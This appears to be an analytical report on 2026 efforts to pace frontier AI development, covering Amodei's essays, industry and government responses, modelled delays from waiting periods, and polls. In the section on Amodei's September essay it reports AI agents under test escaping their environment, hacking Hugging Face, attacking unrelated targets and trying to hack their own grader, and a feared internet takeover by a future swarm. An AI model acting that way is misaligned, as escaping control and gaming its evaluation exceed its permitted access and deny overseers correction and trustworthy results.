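In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They pointed out that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. A later copy has 1,386 names.

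Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. But they asked only for a way to slow or stop AI development, not for anyone to use it yet. Someone who wanted AI to advance at full speed until a serious accident could have signed in good conscience. They asked for much less than most signatories of the 2023 letter, despite having far more power over AI development.

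Their personal comments help explain why. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, thought pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

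Anthropic had already taken a similar position. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company said it would spend months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes in his commentary on Amodei's September essay, the company said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

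### Amodei's September essay

In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable. On 12 September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

One was recursive self-improvement. Since roughly that summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Later evidence is mixed. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. The companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things.

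His other reason was an accident in July, when a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

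He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, about the same access as its own employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
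3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step would let rivals and governments check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, but it does not itself slow AI down. The second step would limit the pace, but some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, so Amodei wants governments to support them.

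Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only so much on their own, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies that slowed by more than their lead over China. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, the first two steps could therefore add at most a year, and usually less, while he hopes for an extra year or two. The rest would have to come from a longer lead, perhaps through tighter chip controls, or from an agreement with China.

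### What the other companies agreed to

The replies came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early in the afternoon and promised to admit independent evaluators too. In the evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. In an interview released that day, Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, Berkowitz reported.

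Pacing was easier to agree to because nobody had defined it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what it means or how to implement it. He describes it as choosing how fast AI develops, which can include speeding up when people are comfortable with the risks. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more strictly as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A company could support pacing in Leicht's sense without building anything later than it had planned. In their replies, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a direction but did not specify a level of capability or a speed.

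Critics also doubted their motives. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic, which went public in November. Companies that are behind can also have selfish reasons to support a slowdown, since a slower leader is easier to catch. It is therefore hard to judge anyone's sincerity from the endorsements alone.

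Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that a company has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

The companies' request for legal help is also contentious. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a joint slowdown might need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. An exemption could protect the largest companies from competition, but without some kind of government approval, company lawyers would have a good excuse for never discussing a joint slowdown.

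David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt for the November elections.

People who want a prohibition thought the proposal far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop the car. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he co-wrote, calls for measures to keep anyone from building it for 20 years.

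Whether slowing AI development is enough to avoid disaster depends on what researchers can learn in the meantime. If they can identify the danger by studying today's models, as Amodei believes, slower development gives them more time to do so. If the danger appears only in much more capable models, slower development would still lead to disaster.

### Agreements that set no speed limit

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The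 Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the commitments limits the pace of AI development.

The United States and China also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written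 statement from the talks included this.

These talks have not slowed development either. The incident channel is still a practical start, because governments that intend to restrain each other need a way to ask what has just happened in the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues at MIRI include similar information exchanges among the early steps they propose towards a treaty.

On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), so the Paris Call doesn't limit the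 pace of AI development.

The US government has used stronger powers than any of these. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from training the next one, but the episode suggests that the government can act quickly against a leading company.

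### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to slow some of its own work. The company had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. It therefore delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if Anthropic was not ready in January.

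The Straits Times reported that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the company was risking almost half of that lead.

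He also described what he wants from Congress. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. This power would supply the force that Karpf found missing from the September plan.

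Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Without the wait, a company could use a new model to start developing its successor the day the model was finished, and then do the same with the successor.

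Anthropic will try this voluntarily, but for only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström decided that he had been too generous in September and raised the new speed of the car in his analogy from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour.

A law would also have to define when the wait begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact weights. Changing the weights would change the hash, so a company could not swap in a newer model and claim that it had already waited. During the wait, staff could use that version only for safety testing. They could continue training it, because delaying training would create an overhang of unused methods.

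Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points. But he considers even the best safety practice that Anthropic offers its rivals as an example "woefully inadequate".

Amodei again rejected going further, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and it is possible to build AI safely. All three are reasons for not wanting a pause, but only the first has much to do with feasibility, and it assumes that China would not stop as well. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So he regards a halt by his own company as possible,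 and his claim that a wider one is infeasible depends on what others would do.

Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan would give up some of America's lead before the United States knew how China would respond. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would keep most of its lead but might never learn what China would have accepted.

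### How much time these measures buy

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Human and AI researchers use chips to develop better methods, those methods lead to more capable AI, and that AI then does more of the research. Many of the model's inputs are unknown, so the forecasters consider a wide range of possible outcomes and report the middle one. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this particular delay.

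The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. If the postponed model would have made the company's researchers 5 per cent faster than their current one does, they would lose about two days of work by going without it for 42 days. They can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the January run should produce a better model than a November run would have.

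Waiting periods have a larger effect because they restrict the research itself. The table gives the median delays that Lifland reports and the figures for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
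| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous, because the rule would have to begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

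The total delay can be longer than any single wait because the waits add up over successive models. But researchers lose much less than the full wait each time, since they can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock find.

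They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months, and a two-year delay almost twelve. But the ratio may fall as waits get longer, since each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. By the same rough ratio, that would delay superintelligence by about a year and a half.

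### What one company's delay can show

Anthropic's delay is evidence against the belief that competition makes any voluntary slowing impossible. The company postponed an important training run in the same month it went public. Its share price was up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the decision. One morning's price doesn't prove much, because many other things affect it, but the delay clearly did not cause a collapse.

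The delay also partly answers Sacks's challenge. Anthropic acted without waiting for the government, and it announced the delay almost four weeks after the election, too late for a campaign stunt. But the company still wants regulation, so the delay does not rule out his other suspicion, that Anthropic hopes to shape the rules in its own favour.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that it was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety, which is a sacrifice. A third thought that someone inside would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could judge better than the commenters by comparing the company's plans from before the decision with how it used its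 chips in November and December.

Even a genuine delay by one company doesn't show whether its rivals would keep an agreement that all of them had joined and could check. The rivals have not promised to match the delay and can use the six weeks to catch up. If they do, that would only confirm the common view that they compete when nothing stops them.

Rivals might also copy Anthropic without an agreement. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. On the day Amodei proposed evaluators, Altman promised to admit them, which fits this account. But admitting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead, while delaying a training run can lose it customers. If OpenAI or Google postponed a run, that would be much better evidence that restraint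 can spread.

The two-to-three-day estimate is also poor evidence against coordinated slowing, since it describes one postponed run at one company. But by the same reasoning, if every company delayed pretraining by six weeks and carried on with its research, dangerous capabilities might still arrive only days later. To delay them by months or years, companies would have to limit the research itself, for instance with long waiting periods or caps on compute for experiments, and would need some way to check that the others were complying.

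## What researchers, the public and forecasters say

Waiting periods and caps on research would bind every company only if they became law, and politicians rarely pass costly laws that voters don't want. Scher and colleagues at MIRI admitted that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Surveys can help show whether the public and AI researchers also lack that will, or whether only their governments do. But surveys measure wishes and expectations, so even unanimous support for a halt wouldn't show that it would last.

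### Whether researchers want to slow down

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question is three years old, which is old for this field. In October 2023 Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences to take part. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) responded.

AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent wanted slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. There was no majority for slowing down, even though the assumption removes the usual objection that rivals would carry on.

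Because 85 per cent of the researchers on the list never responded, the share of the whole list who wanted slower progress could in theory have been anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent. AI Impacts offered a reward for taking part, which probably attracted some people without strong opinions, so the true share was likely much closer to 35 per cent.

Even so, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is more than the share who wanted to slow down, so some researchers saw a substantial risk and still did not want to slow down. This may be because 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey also took place before AI could prove famous conjectures and before employees of the leading companies asked for the means to slow down, so a new survey might well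 give a different result.

### When they expect AGI

In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median date for that was about 69 years later. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so most of the gap must come from the wording.

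Researchers answering the 2047 question also had to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. A halt would be such a disruption, so their forecast applies only if nobody imposes one, and it isn't evidence that AGI would arrive despite one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

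The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

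These dates may be too late. The institute also asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI at most a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Another quarter of the experts had put the chance at 81 per cent or more, so the panel disagreed widely about progress even in a field where success is easy to recognise.

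### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans favour slowing down more consistently than researchers did in 2023. In February 2026, 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64 per cent for "too quickly" and 8 per cent for "too slowly" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower progress between the two polls, apparently with little effect on the public, most of whom already agreed. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76 per cent against 54 per cent).

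Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

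Campaigners can get a higher figure for stopping by asking about it separately. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants to prohibit superintelligence, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Quinnipiac's first option was similar but got less than half as much support, probably in large part because people could choose slowing down instead. Support for a pause hasn't grown much. Roussel and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of Americans backed the six-month pause that the institute called for in 2023.

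The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the clearest test of how a survey's wording affects support for a ban on AI more powerful than today's. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 per cent to 21. The standards would require companies to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, so most of these voters want to shape advanced AI and would accept a ban only if the alternative was to do nothing.

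Polls about particular bills can mislead in the same way. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports support for a bill that would both pause AI and ban superintelligence. Some of the 68 per cent may want only one of these. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that when voters were asked a narrower question in October, just over half opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI.

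The argument that a slowdown would help China seems to persuade voters less than it persuades the government. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Gallup poll, 80 per cent favoured keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent favoured developing it as quickly as possible. Gallup's partner in that poll, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want that result. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults in the Associated Press poll called competing with China highly important.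 But it is easy to agree with a pollster, and support for caution might fall if China took the lead.

### Wide support, low priority

Politicians can ignore a majority view on AI if voters care more about other issues. In September 2026, a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who favours AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last of 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Bores had reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the result more credible.

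Neither party has won over the people who are worried about AI. About four in ten adults in the Associated Press poll trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle it. A candidate could try to win these voters by promising to slow AI down, but those voters might doubt the promise.

Some people who want slower AI progress think nobody can bring it about. Most of those in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected someone to build superhuman AI, even though they wanted a pause. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that AI will take his job, told Ortutay and Sanders that there was nothing he could do to control it. People who feel that way are unlikely to campaign for a halt, which is one way that believing AGI is inevitable can make it so.

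A treaty would need support abroad as well. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent of British respondents favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. People in China seem much more enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents are mostly better educated and urban. People who like AI products might still want limits on superintelligence. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so their own view of the danger probably matters more than these poll results.

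### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They supported restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres completely, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

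These votes are better evidence than polls of what people will give up, because a town that refuses a data centre loses jobs and property tax. But most voters weren't trying to prevent AGI. Trapnell lists their worries as water, electricity, land, noise and strain on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution. A company could answer most of these objections by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else. The residents of Piqua can still use ChatGPT, so the vote doesn't show that they would give up AI.

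The measures have little to do with AGI, as the 25-megawatt limit shows. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site within the limit could run about 18,000 of them. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about five weeks.

Some of these voters might also have settled for less than a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, 38 per cent chose an identically worded ban and 47 per cent preferred the safeguarded data centre.

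Local bans could slow AI a little if enough places adopted them. Developers would search longer for sites and pay more for them, much as delay and uncertainty raised the cost of American nuclear power. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio also elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate after he attacked his opponent as "the face of data centers". His victory gives other politicians a reason to take up the issue, though they will probably offer lower electricity bills rather than bans.

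### The odds of a lasting halt

A forecast that governments will order a pause or sign a treaty means little without exact terms. For example, the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026. Someone could count that as a government-ordered pause, although the company could still train new models. A useful forecasting question would specify the countries, the size of training run they must forbid and the date by which the ban must be in force.

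Forecasters would also have to estimate separately whether a treaty would be signed, take effect and last. Suppose they put the chance of the United States and China signing a binding limit by 2030 at 10 per cent, and the chance of a signed limit taking effect at 50 per cent. If it then had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of a limit that lasted ten years would be only about 4 per cent.

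The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough upper limit on how likely experts think permanent prevention is. If there is an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, the remaining 20 per cent must cover a lasting halt and every other obstacle, such as stalled research, a war that destroys the chip factories, or a panel that never agrees that a machine qualifies. The median expert must therefore consider a halt that lasts until 2100 unlikely. A pause of five or ten years would still easily fit the forecast, since the experts' dates are spread over most of the century.

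Even that ceiling depends on political judgements, which AI experts are not especially qualified to make. Experts on nuclear weapons made similar judgements in the 1960s and predicted far more nuclear powers than emerged.
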